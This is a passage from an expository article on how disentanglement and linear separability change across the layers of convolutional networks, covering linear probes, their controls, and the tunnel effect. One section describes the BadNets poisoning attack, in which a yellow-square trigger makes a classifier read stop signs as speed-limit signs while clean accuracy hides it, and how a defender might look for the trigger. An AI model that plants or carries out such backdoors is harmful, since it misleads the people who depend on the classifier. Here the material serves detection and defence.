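# Layer-wise Disentanglement of Features in Convolutional Networks

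## What "disentangled" means in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network takes in an image and computes a series of intermediate representations, one per layer, each built from the one before. In a classifier, the last representation yields a label such as "stop sign". Researchers often describe the later representations as more "disentangled" than the earlier ones, and people who defend networks against tampering rely on some version of that claim when they choose which layer to inspect. But the word has at least three meanings, and a layer can be disentangled in one sense without being disentangled in another.

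### From pixels to a label

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. The first convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three or five pixels on a side. For each filter, the network multiplies the pixel values in one patch of the image by the corresponding weights, then adds up the products and a constant. It repeats this calculation across the image with the same weights. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel, which researchers usually treat as one unit of the layer. Each number in a channel is an activation, and all of a layer's activations for a given image make up that layer's representation of the image.

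Two simple operations come between the convolutions. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Without a nonlinear operation such as this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Pooling replaces each small block of a channel with its average or maximum, which shrinks the grid.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a digit classifier small enough to follow number by number. Its input is a 28 by 28 greyscale image. Sixteen 5 by 5 filters produce sixteen channels of 24 by 24, since a five-pixel filter fits into 28 pixels at 24 positions. Averaging over 2 by 2 blocks reduces each channel to 12 by 12. Thirty-two more 5 by 5 filters, each spanning all sixteen channels, produce thirty-two channels of 8 by 8, so every unit in this layer combines the outputs of many units in the layer before. Another round of averaging leaves 512 numbers.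 Two fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, turn these into ten scores, one per digit.

Networks for photographs are much deeper, and simply stacking more layers stops working at some point. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 56-layer network fitted its own training images worse than a 20-layer one. Their remedy was the residual block, which computes

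y = F(x) + x

where x is the block's input and F stands for two or three convolutional layers. A shortcut carries x past those layers unchanged, and a ReLU follows the addition. If a block has nothing useful to add, training can push F towards zero. This matters for any comparison between layers, because the output of a block is its input plus an adjustment, and He and colleagues found that the learned adjustments were generally small. Neighbouring blocks of such a network (a ResNet) therefore tend to have a good deal in common.

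The 18-layer ResNet has four stages, which output 64 channels of 56 by 56, 128 of 28 by 28, 256 of 14 by 14 and 512 of 7 by 7. Global average pooling, which *Network In Network* (2013) proposed, then averages each channel over all its positions. This leaves 512 numbers and discards most of the information about where in the image anything was. These numbers are the penultimate layer, the last representation before the classifier.

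The final classifier is linear. Write h for the penultimate representation. Each class k has a list of weights w and a constant b, and its score is

s(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

The network predicts the class with the highest score. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order. Two classes j and k tie wherever s(j) = s(k), and the points h that satisfy this equation form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. A network can therefore classify well only if its penultimate layer puts the classes on the right sides of these flat boundaries. The arithmetic doesn't require this of earlier layers.

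### Three meanings of one word

One meaning of "disentangled", which comes from neuroscience, is that classes are easy to separate. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, asked why it is hard to recognise a face across changes of pose, distance and lighting. They pictured each image as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. When a face turns or nods, its point moves over a curved surface, which they called the object's manifold. A second face has its own manifold. If a flat boundary can pass between the two, a weighted sum with a threshold can tell the faces apart in any pose. No such boundary exists at the level of the retina, where the manifolds fold around each other. Because they do not touch, the information about identity is still present, but a weighted sum with a threshold cannot extract it.

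They hypothesized that successive stages of the visual pathway flatten these manifolds and pull them apart. In support, they cited recordings from about 200 neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, the last area of that pathway. Simple linear classifiers could identify an object's category from these recordings despite changes in position and size, and more powerful classifiers did little better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large population modelled on the first cortical area, though those neurons were simulated rather than recorded.

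The idea applies readily to artificial networks, whose final layer is itself such a read-out. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 (a plain stack of layers without shortcuts) and found that the manifolds of different classes became easier to separate as a network learned features useful for its task. They looked mainly at how the last layer changed during training. To compare separability across layers, researchers more often use linear probes, linear classifiers trained on one layer's frozen activations.

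In a different usage, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated a representation as disentangled to the degree that single units match single concepts that people can name. Earlier researchers had found units like this, including one that responds to table lamps in a network trained to classify places and one that responds to bicycle wheels in an object classifier. If units matched concepts in this way, an analyst could interpret a network one unit at a time. A network can also encode a concept in a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of several units. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that this happens often, but their measure deliberately excludes such cases.

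The remaining meaning comes from representation learning, the study of how models can find useful descriptions of data. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, noted that light sources, object shapes and surface materials interact to produce an image's pixels, and that a shadow can look like the edge of an object. They wanted representations that separate these factors of variation, so that pose, colour and shape each have their own directions. They distinguished this goal from invariance, which drops whatever the current task does not need. A disentangled representation keeps that information, because it is often hard to tell beforehand which factors will matter. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) made the goal more concrete by proposing that a simple transformation should recover each factor, ideally a linear one that depends on only a few elements of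 the representation.

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) noted in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* that the field had not agreed on whether each factor needs its own axis, and proposed a definition based on transformations. Their example is a small grid world with one object that can move sideways, move up or down, or change colour. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces such that a change of colour alters only the colour subspace, and likewise for each kind of movement. A subspace may have several dimensions and need not align with the coordinate axes. The definition depends on a chosen list of transformations, and some lists cannot be split into independent parts. For example, turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result if the order is reversed, so rotations in three dimensions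 have to share a subspace.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) found that there is still no consensus on what "disentangled" means, and that some researchers still require each coordinate to correspond to one factor. Others use a working test. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of molecules rather than images, counts composition and geometry as linearly disentangled if a linear probe can still recover the geometry after a linear projection has removed the composition signal.

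A classifier does not strictly need factorization, meaning separate directions for separate factors. DiCarlo and Cox illustrated this with two simulated populations of neurons. In the first, no neuron's response depended on pose, so each face's manifold shrank to a point. In the second, the neurons had only limited tolerance to pose, and the manifolds were flat and aligned with each other, so a read-out could recover pose as well as identity. A flat boundary separated the two faces equally well in both populations.

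Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured which of these strategies artificial networks follow. They took 100 base scenes, varied the object's pose, the camera viewpoint, the background and the lighting one at a time, and compared the final layers of many trained networks with that of an untrained ResNet-50. Factorization was higher in the trained networks for all four. Invariance was typically higher for background and lighting but lower for pose and viewpoint. Trained networks therefore keep some information beyond the class. Because the comparison covers only final layers, it doesn't show where in the network the factors separate.

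Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, use "untangled" for classes that a flat boundary can separate, and "disentangled" for codes that abstract one variable while keeping information about others. Other authors use these terms more loosely, so linear separability, concept alignment and factorization are safer names for the three properties.

### Rotating two units

A layer with only two units is enough to show that the properties differ. Suppose the layer receives four traffic signs. Its first unit, u₁, outputs 1 for a red sign and 0 for a blue one; its second, u₂, outputs 1 for a round sign and 0 for a square one. The task is to tell red from blue. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two new units:

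v₁ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and v₂ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2

| Sign | Original units (u₁, u₂) | Rotated units (v₁, v₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Red, square | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Blue, round | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Red, round | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The line u₁ = 0.5 separates red from blue before the rotation, and the line v₁ + v₂ = 0.71 separates them afterwards. Every sign lies at a distance of 0.5 from the line in both cases. However, the units are no longer aligned with the concepts. The unit v₁ outputs 0 for both the blue square sign and the red round one, and v₂ outputs 0.71 for both the red square sign and the blue round one. No threshold on either unit picks out red, or round, because each concept is now spread across both units. The representation is still factorized, because a change of colour still moves the point at right angles to a change of shape.

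The argument holds at any size. Bau and colleagues write a network as g(f(x)), where f covers the layers up to the one under study and g the rest. If Q is a rotation and r = Qf(x) the rotated representation, then a network that computes g(Qᵀr) gives the same outputs as before, since Qᵀ undoes Q. Accuracy therefore cannot reveal whether units match concepts. When they rotated a real layer, most of the matches disappeared. (A ReLU never outputs −0.71. The rotated layer is something an analyst computes from recorded activations.)

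Other changes to the toy layer break other properties. Suppose the units stay the same but the task is to pick out signs that are either red and round or blue and square. These two signs sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the other two, even though each unit still matches one concept and the factors still lie at right angles. If roundness instead moves the point by (0.4, 1) rather than (0, 1), the line u₁ − 0.4u₂ = 0.5 still separates red from blue, but colour and shape now partly share a direction. In a simulation by Lindsey and Issa, linear classifiers trained on only a few noisy examples did worse when the two directions were not at right angles.

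### The trigger as a fourth thing to separate

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a network and that stays dormant until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. For example, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier might label ordinary signs correctly but answer "speed limit" for any sign with a small yellow square stuck on it. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target class. Images with the trigger are called poisoned samples, and images without it are called benign.

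Gu and colleagues built a narrower version that affected only stop signs. They copied training images of stop signs, put a yellow square on the sign in each copy, labeled the copies "speed limit", and added them to the training data. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs (its attack success rate). Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies, so a user who tested it on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to suspect it.

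A defender who has such a network but does not know the trigger can record the activations at every layer, and needs to know at which layer the trigger's traces are separate from ordinary features. Gu and colleagues found that this layer differed between two tasks. In their digit classifier, where the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern in a fixed corner, some filters in the first layer appeared to be dedicated to it. In the traffic-sign network they saw no such filters, but the last convolutional layer contained three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. They suspected that the network had to build its trigger detector over several layers because the signs varied in size and angle. This evidence comes from looking at pictures of filters and at averaged activations in a few networks, but one intervention supports it. They multiplied the input weights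 of the three groups of neurons by 20 in the traffic-sign network, which had learned American signs, and then retrained its fully connected layers for Swedish signs. The resulting network correctly classified 45.1% of images with the trigger, compared with 61.6% for a network made without the multiplication. Accuracy on clean images differed less, at 68.3% compared with 74.9%.

The defender needs a gap between poisoned samples and benign samples of the target class, and none of the three properties guarantees one. Linear separability concerns the labels the network assigns, and a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign receive the same label. Both only have to land on the same side of the final classifier's boundary, where they may form one cluster or two. Concept alignment depends on a list of named concepts, which does not include an unknown trigger, and a yellow square may excite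 units that respond to yellow things in general. Factorization is relative to a chosen set of factors. A layer can keep pose, colour and shape in separate directions while the trigger moves the image along the direction that marks speed-limit signs. A poisoned stop sign can then be indistinguishable from an ordinary speed-limit sign at that layer, and the defender has to examine another layer.

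## How a layer-by-layer linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016) brought linear probes to computer vision in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places in the network at once. This comparison slightly overstates how directly a probe measures the network, because part of a probe's score can come from its own weights.

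### Fitting one probe per layer

The analyst starts with a trained network and keeps its weights fixed. Labelled images go through the network, and the analyst stores the activations at layer k as one long list of numbers, h_k. The probe converts this list into a probability for each class:

p = softmax(W h_k + b)

The probe has the same form as the network's own final classifier, with one row of weights in W and one constant in b per class. Fitting means choosing W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which for one image is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the probe assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes add much more to the total. The analyst then measures the probe's error on held-out images and repeats the process with a new W and b at the next layer, which produces a curve of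 held-out error against depth.

Storing the activations first saves a lot of time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through a ResNet-50, but could read the stored activations for about 6,000 images per second from disk.

A probe can also be trained on labels other than the classes the network learned. With pose labels, for example, the same procedure measures how well a flat boundary separates poses at each layer. However, someone has to choose the property and label it beforehand. Belinkov (2021) lists this as a limitation in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method's use on language models. A defender who has no poisoned samples to label therefore cannot fit a probe for an unknown trigger.

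The cross-entropy is a convex function of W and b, meaning that a line segment between any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. Any local minimum is therefore also a global one, so when two layers give different errors, the reason is not that the optimiser got stuck in a bad local minimum at one of them. If the classes are perfectly separable, there is no finite minimum, because scaling up W keeps lowering the loss. Stopping early or penalising large weights deals with this. Alain and Bengio thought it premature to add hidden layers to their probes, because the problem would no longer be convex.

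Some researchers fit a probe while the network is still learning, so they have to prevent the probe from affecting the network. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. If the probe's gradients flowed back into the network, the earlier layers would change to make layer k more separable, and the probe would alter the features it was meant to measure. Inception v3, another image classifier, has an extra classifier partway through that is designed to affect training. For a probe, the programmer adds a stop-gradient operation, which passes h_k forward unchanged and blocks the gradients on the way back. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) trained its probe this way alongside an image model that learned without labels. A new probe, fitted after the model had finished learning, matched it.

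### Less information, better probes

Each layer computes its output from the layer before it and from nothing else, so it cannot add information about the image's label. The data processing inequality states this formally. If Z depends on X only through Y, written X → Y → Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Let X be the label, Y the activations at one layer and Z those at the next. The deeper layer then holds at most as much information about the label as the shallower one. Yet Alain and Bengio found that probes on deeper layers made fewer errors, almost without exception.

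The two facts are compatible because a linear probe can use only the information that weighted sums can extract. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a picture of a lion and a printout of the bytes in an image file of it. The printout contains more information, but a person on the savannah could recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

The four traffic signs of the earlier example show how a layer can lose information and gain separability in one step. Unit u₁ stood for red and u₂ for round, and no straight line could separate the red round and blue square signs from the other two. Let the next layer compute

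a₁ = ReLU(u₁ − u₂) and a₂ = ReLU(u₂ − u₁)

The red square sign is now at (1, 0), the blue round one is at (0, 1), and the other two are both at (0, 0). The line a₁ + a₂ = 0.5 separates the classes. But nothing later in the network can distinguish the red round sign from the blue square one, since their activations are identical. If the four signs are equally common, the information about colour has fallen from one bit to half a bit. The information about the task label is still one bit, though in a different form.

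The improvement comes from the ReLU, since a linear probe on weighted sums of u₁ and u₂ is another linear probe on the original units. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for their own measure in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. The measure counts how many samples of other classes remain on the same side of a flat boundary as the target class when the whole target class has to stay on that side. An affine map (weighted sums plus constants) leaves the count unchanged if it never sends two different points to the same place. A convolution is an affine map, so it determines the coordinates on which the ReLU acts. Wei and colleagues also point out that an activation function can undo an existing separation, so separability need not improve at every layer.

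### When a layer has more dimensions than there are samples

In ResNet-50, a deeper relative of the 18-layer network described earlier, several layers output 1,024 channels of 14 by 14, or 14 × 14 × 1,024 = 200,704 activations per image. A probe for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, needs one weight per activation for each class, or about 201 million weights. Averaging each channel over its 196 positions reduces the activations to 1,024 numbers per image, so the probe needs only about 1 million weights.

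Alain and Bengio used this averaging for their ResNet-50 probes. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) kept slightly more of the layout by averaging over four quadrants of each channel. The choice affects how layers compare, because channels become smaller and more numerous with depth:

| Layer output in ResNet-50 | All activations | Four averages per channel | One average per channel |
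|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 | 2,048 | 512 |
| 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 8,192 | 2,048 |

The probe has the most inputs at shallow layers, but averaging over positions reverses this, so some of a deep layer's advantage may come from its wider probe. Averaging also dilutes responses confined to a small area. If a unit responds to a trigger at only one of 196 positions, that response is divided by 196 in the average.

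An analyst could instead keep the same number of activations at every layer. For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio chose 1,000 at random from each layer and used the same ones throughout. They conceded that this favoured a layer with 4,000 activations, which kept a quarter of them, over one with 426,320, and that they had found no simple fair solution. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplied the activations at each layer of a language model by a fixed random matrix, which reduced them to 64 mixtures of the original numbers. When every layer has the same number of inputs, probe width cannot explain the remaining differences between layers. A low score is harder to interpret, because the compression may have removed information that the layer contained.

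Width matters so much because, with enough dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce almost any labelling of the training images. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives the derivation. Write C(p, N) for the number of ways to divide p points in N dimensions into two groups that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Now add one more point. Some of the old divisions have a separating hyperplane that passes exactly through the new point. Tilting it slightly puts the point on either side, so each of these divisions produces two new ones. Every other division produces one. There are C(p, N − 1) divisions of the kind that doubles, because forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension. Hence

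C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and, starting from a single point, which can go in either group,

C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

The formula matches the traffic sign example. A probe's constant b acts as one extra dimension, so the two units give N = 3, and with four signs the formula yields 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 16 ways to label four signs with two labels, and a line can produce all of them except the labeling that groups red round with blue square and the same labeling with its labels swapped.

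*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives the share of all two-class labellings that a flat boundary can separate. The share is 1 when there are no more points than dimensions, one half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and close to 0 far beyond that. Ten thousand images in 200,704 dimensions are far fewer points than dimensions, so a flat boundary can separate them under any assignment of two labels, even a random one. With more classes, each row of W can separate one class from the rest. After averaging, the same 10,000 images occupy 1,024 dimensions, and the separable share is below one in 10^1,000.

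Cover's count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a weak condition and notes that if the points all lie in a smaller subspace, the theorem still holds with that subspace's dimension in place of N. But Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the condition usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, as researchers often assume images do. They divide such data into components and find that the capacity, the number of points at which half of the labellings remain separable, is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. The figure of 200,704 is therefore an upper limit, and the effective number for real activations may be much smaller.

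A perfect score on the training images doesn't show that a wide layer separates the classes, because a probe with enough weights can fit even random labels. Testing on held-out images removes the worst of this problem, since fitting random labels doesn't help the probe classify new images. But a probe with far more weights than training samples can also fit chance patterns in its training set and do badly on new images, which makes the layer look less separable than it is.

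### What each control rules out

A probe accuracy of 87.8%, to use Belinkov's example, could be good or bad. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions that a language model saw in training, treats a probe's accuracy as meaningful only relative to a declared control.

The most basic control is to probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. That network has learned nothing, so the probe's accuracy comes from the pixels and the architecture. This accuracy can be high. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained convolutional network for handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% at a later layer, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. If they had probed only the trained network, they might have credited training with an improvement that random filters also produce.

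*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* randomly reassigned the training labels, left the activations and test labels unchanged, and refitted the probe. This keeps the number of samples per class but breaks the link between labels and activations, so any remaining accuracy on held-out data comes from the class balance or the fitting procedure.

This check has a gap. It cannot detect a probe that memorises something that recurs in both the training and the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, closed the gap for language models. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which each word receives a tag such as noun or verb. Their control task gives every distinct word a random tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. A probe can do well on it only by recognising the word and having memorised its tag. They defined

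selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and measured it on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers. They also tried an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors, and compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have a hidden layer and can draw curved boundaries. The control accuracies below follow from the accuracies and selectivities that they report.

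| Representation | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| First layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| First layer | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Second layer | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

The first layer has higher probe accuracy than the second, which scores about the same as an untrained layer. But the second layer has higher selectivity than both. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. The ranking of layers can therefore reverse depending on the measure, which weakens any claim about depth based on probe accuracy. At the first layer, the MLP gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the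 control task, so its small advantage may come entirely from memorising. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes, though the measure has critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the assumption that a control score reflects the probe alone. In Hewitt and Liang's results, the linear probe's control accuracy ranges from 65% to 76% across three representations, but it would be the same for all three if it depended only on the probe. Selectivity is therefore better understood as a property of the probe and the layer together.

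Images have no counterpart to a recurring word, and Belinkov found it unclear how to extend control tasks beyond word-level labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one way to do this. Probes on a language model might merely detect how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from, so one of the paper's controls gave each position in the chain a random label. The same approach could work for anything that recurs in an image dataset. For example, if a traffic-sign dataset contained many photographs of each physical sign, each sign could receive a random label, and a probe that scored well would be recognising individual signs.

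When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe can show whether the information is absent or encoded nonlinearly. Belinkov's review says that some researchers prefer the simplest possible probe, so that success can be attributed to the representation, while others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information present. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the field still disagrees. For questions about linear separability, the linear probe is the right choice by definition. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) used both kinds on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In an early layer, a nonlinear probe (an MLP) extracted more about spatial relations than a linear probe did, though no more than it could get from a plain list of the caption's words. At the last layer, switching to an MLP barely helped,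 which suggests that the model had lost the relation and was not just encoding it nonlinearly. On the word lists, the MLP did worse than the linear probe, so a more flexible probe does not always perform better.

A more flexible probe needs its own control. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, trained MLPs of increasing width on both true and shuffled labels. An improvement counts as evidence of nonlinear information only if it is clearly larger on the true labels than on the shuffled ones.

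No version of the probe measures how far apart the classes lie. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared linear probes on a 152-layer ResNet with a clustering method that ignores labels. A probe uses the labels, so it can divide an evenly filled cloud of points, whereas the clustering method finds groups only where sparse regions separate them. Once a probe's accuracy levels off, it no longer shows differences between the remaining layers, but distance-based measures still can.

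### Decodable but unused

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier has to tell red from blue and gives u₂, the unit for roundness, a weight of zero. A probe for roundness will score 100% on this layer even though roundness has no effect on the output. High accuracy shows that a feature is decodable, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov describes a more realistic case, in which researchers trained language models on data where a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property anyway.

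Testing for use requires an intervention. For two classes, let ŵ be the probe's direction scaled to length 1. The analyst replaces h with

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

which sets the component along ŵ to zero, lets the remaining layers compute from h′, and records how much the network's accuracy drops. In a convolutional layer where the probe works on channel averages, the same subtraction at every position removes the direction from the averages too. Researchers have usually interpreted a large drop as a sign that the network needs the feature, and no drop as a sign that it does not.

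In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) shows that neither conclusion follows. A layer might store the same feature y twice, as h = (y, y), and a probe might use only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y perfectly. If the network also reads the first copy, its accuracy collapses even though the layer still contains y. Its accuracy doesn't change if it reads the second copy, even though it depends on y. Jiang found both patterns in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking the nesting depth of brackets. After the removal, a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case he checked.

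The remedy is to keep fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beats chance, before measuring the loss in accuracy. Removing many directions does harm whatever they encode, so Jiang compared the result with removing the same number of random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the feature lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, against less than 0.03 for random directions. Some representations that had looked irrelevant in the single-direction test turned out to account for most of the task performance. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, so a nonlinear copy of the feature might remain.

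*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a language model's activations into many learned features. Some matter only to a probe for truthfulness, and some matter to both the probe and the model. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but the shared features had far more influence on the model's behaviour. Removing them turned 86 of the model's 800 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, without making it more accurate.

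These experiments used language and other sequence models, but Gu and colleagues relied on the same reasoning when they amplified suspected trigger neurons in convolutional networks, as described earlier. Of these results, Jiang's comparison across depth most complicates the choice of which layer to inspect. In every pretrained model he studied, probe accuracy peaked several blocks deeper than the layer where removing the probe's direction did the most damage. If convolutional networks behave similarly, the layer where a trigger is easiest to read may not be the one where the network relies on it most.

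## What probes found about depth

Probes for the classes a network has learned almost always do better at deeper layers, while probes for other labels often do worse. The size of the drop depends on the network and its training data. Any claim about depth therefore has to be limited to particular labels.

### The classes the network learned

Alain and Bengio first used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and they attached probes before and after each convolution, ReLU and pooling step. Before training, random filters reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%. After training, the error fell from each probe to the next, apart from a small kink just before the ReLU of the first fully connected layer. But digits are a poor test of what training adds, because the random filters left only two percentage points of error to remove.

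ImageNet is much harder, since a guess among its 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time. Alain and Bengio downloaded a trained ResNet-50, averaged each channel over its positions, and fitted a probe after each of the sixteen residual blocks. On the image itself, where averaging leaves only three numbers, the probe's error was 0.99. The blocks form four stages, and the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next:

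| Blocks | Channels (probe inputs) | Error after the stage's first block | Error after its last block | Fall within the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 4–7 | 512 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The error goes up only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 between the seventh and eighth blocks.

The deepest probes have eight times as many inputs as the shallowest, but most of the improvement (0.53 of the total fall of 0.63) occurs within stages, where the width stays the same. The three steps that double the width account for the other 0.10, and one of them is the small reversal. Even that 0.10 may have little to do with width, because each of these steps also adds a block of computation.

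Averaging also makes the comparison between stages less fair. Each average covers 784 positions in the second stage but only 49 in the last, so the shallower probes lose more of the image's layout, which may explain some of the high error at early blocks. The grid size doesn't change within a stage either, so the fall from 0.77 to 0.51 in the third stage is the cleanest evidence in the table.

In Inception v3, the error also fell almost without interruption towards the output. Each of the 17 probes used 1,000 activations. The sampling was uneven, but 13 of the locations had more than 100,000 activations, so the probes there used less than 1% of the layer.

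The training loss is computed from the last layer's output, so any separability at earlier layers is a by-product. Adding layers doesn't automatically produce it. In another experiment, Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers for MNIST, too deep to train in the ordinary way, and added a shortcut around the first half. The network then learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

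### Networks that finish early

In ResNet-50, the probe error is still falling at the last block. In other networks, probes reach most of the final accuracy at much earlier layers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which have ten classes each, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. They looked for the first layer at which a probe reached 95% or 98% of the network's final accuracy.

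| Network | Training images | Layer reaching 95% | Layer reaching 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-layer MLP | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

Masarczyk and colleagues called the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. In VGG-19, the tunnel makes up more than half of the network. Adding layers to an MLP lengthened only the tunnel, which still began at the fourth layer. The tunnel began earlier when there were fewer classes. A ResNet-34 that learned only three of the CINIC-10 classes reached 95% at layer 9 instead of layer 17.

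By the same definition, however, the ResNet-50 that Alain and Bengio probed has no tunnel. Its probe accuracy was 0.61 after the fifteenth block and 0.69 after the sixteenth, so the fifteenth block reached only 88% of the final value.

The tunnel adds little accuracy, but it changes the representation. Masarczyk and colleagues counted the directions in which a layer's activations vary, ignoring any whose variance was below a thousandth of the largest. In the tunnels of the MLP and VGG-19, this count fell to roughly the number of classes. In ResNet-34, it stayed higher and briefly jumped at layer 29. Training changed the tunnel's weights much less than the extractor's, but resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values severely reduced accuracy.

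Ten directions are enough to separate ten classes but can hold little other information. To test this, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never learned. In most cases, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and declined from there. The decline was smallest on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but takes its photographs from ImageNet. These results suggest that the tunnel removes distinctions the training labels did not require, and that accuracy falls less when the photographs are new but the classes are familiar.

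Masarczyk and colleagues measured the loss in a related experiment. They trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, which made it forget much of what it had learned about the first five. They then fitted a new linear classifier for the first five classes. Its accuracy was 74.4% when attached directly to the extractor, but only 56.1% when the activations passed through a tunnel before reaching it. That tunnel came from the earlier stage of training, when the network was learning those same five classes.

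### When the tunnel appears

All of these networks were trained on tiny images, most with ten classes or fewer. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect holds under other conditions. They trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes, mostly using 100 ImageNet classes at resolutions from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels.

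They also objected to locating the tunnel by accuracy on the learned classes. In one 17-layer VGG network, the probe for these classes reached 95% of its final accuracy at layer 14, while average accuracy on eight other datasets had been falling since layer 9. For several layers, then, the representation was improving for one set of labels and deteriorating for another. Harun and colleagues therefore measured the loss itself:

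r = 100 × (accuracy at the penultimate layer) / (accuracy at the best layer)

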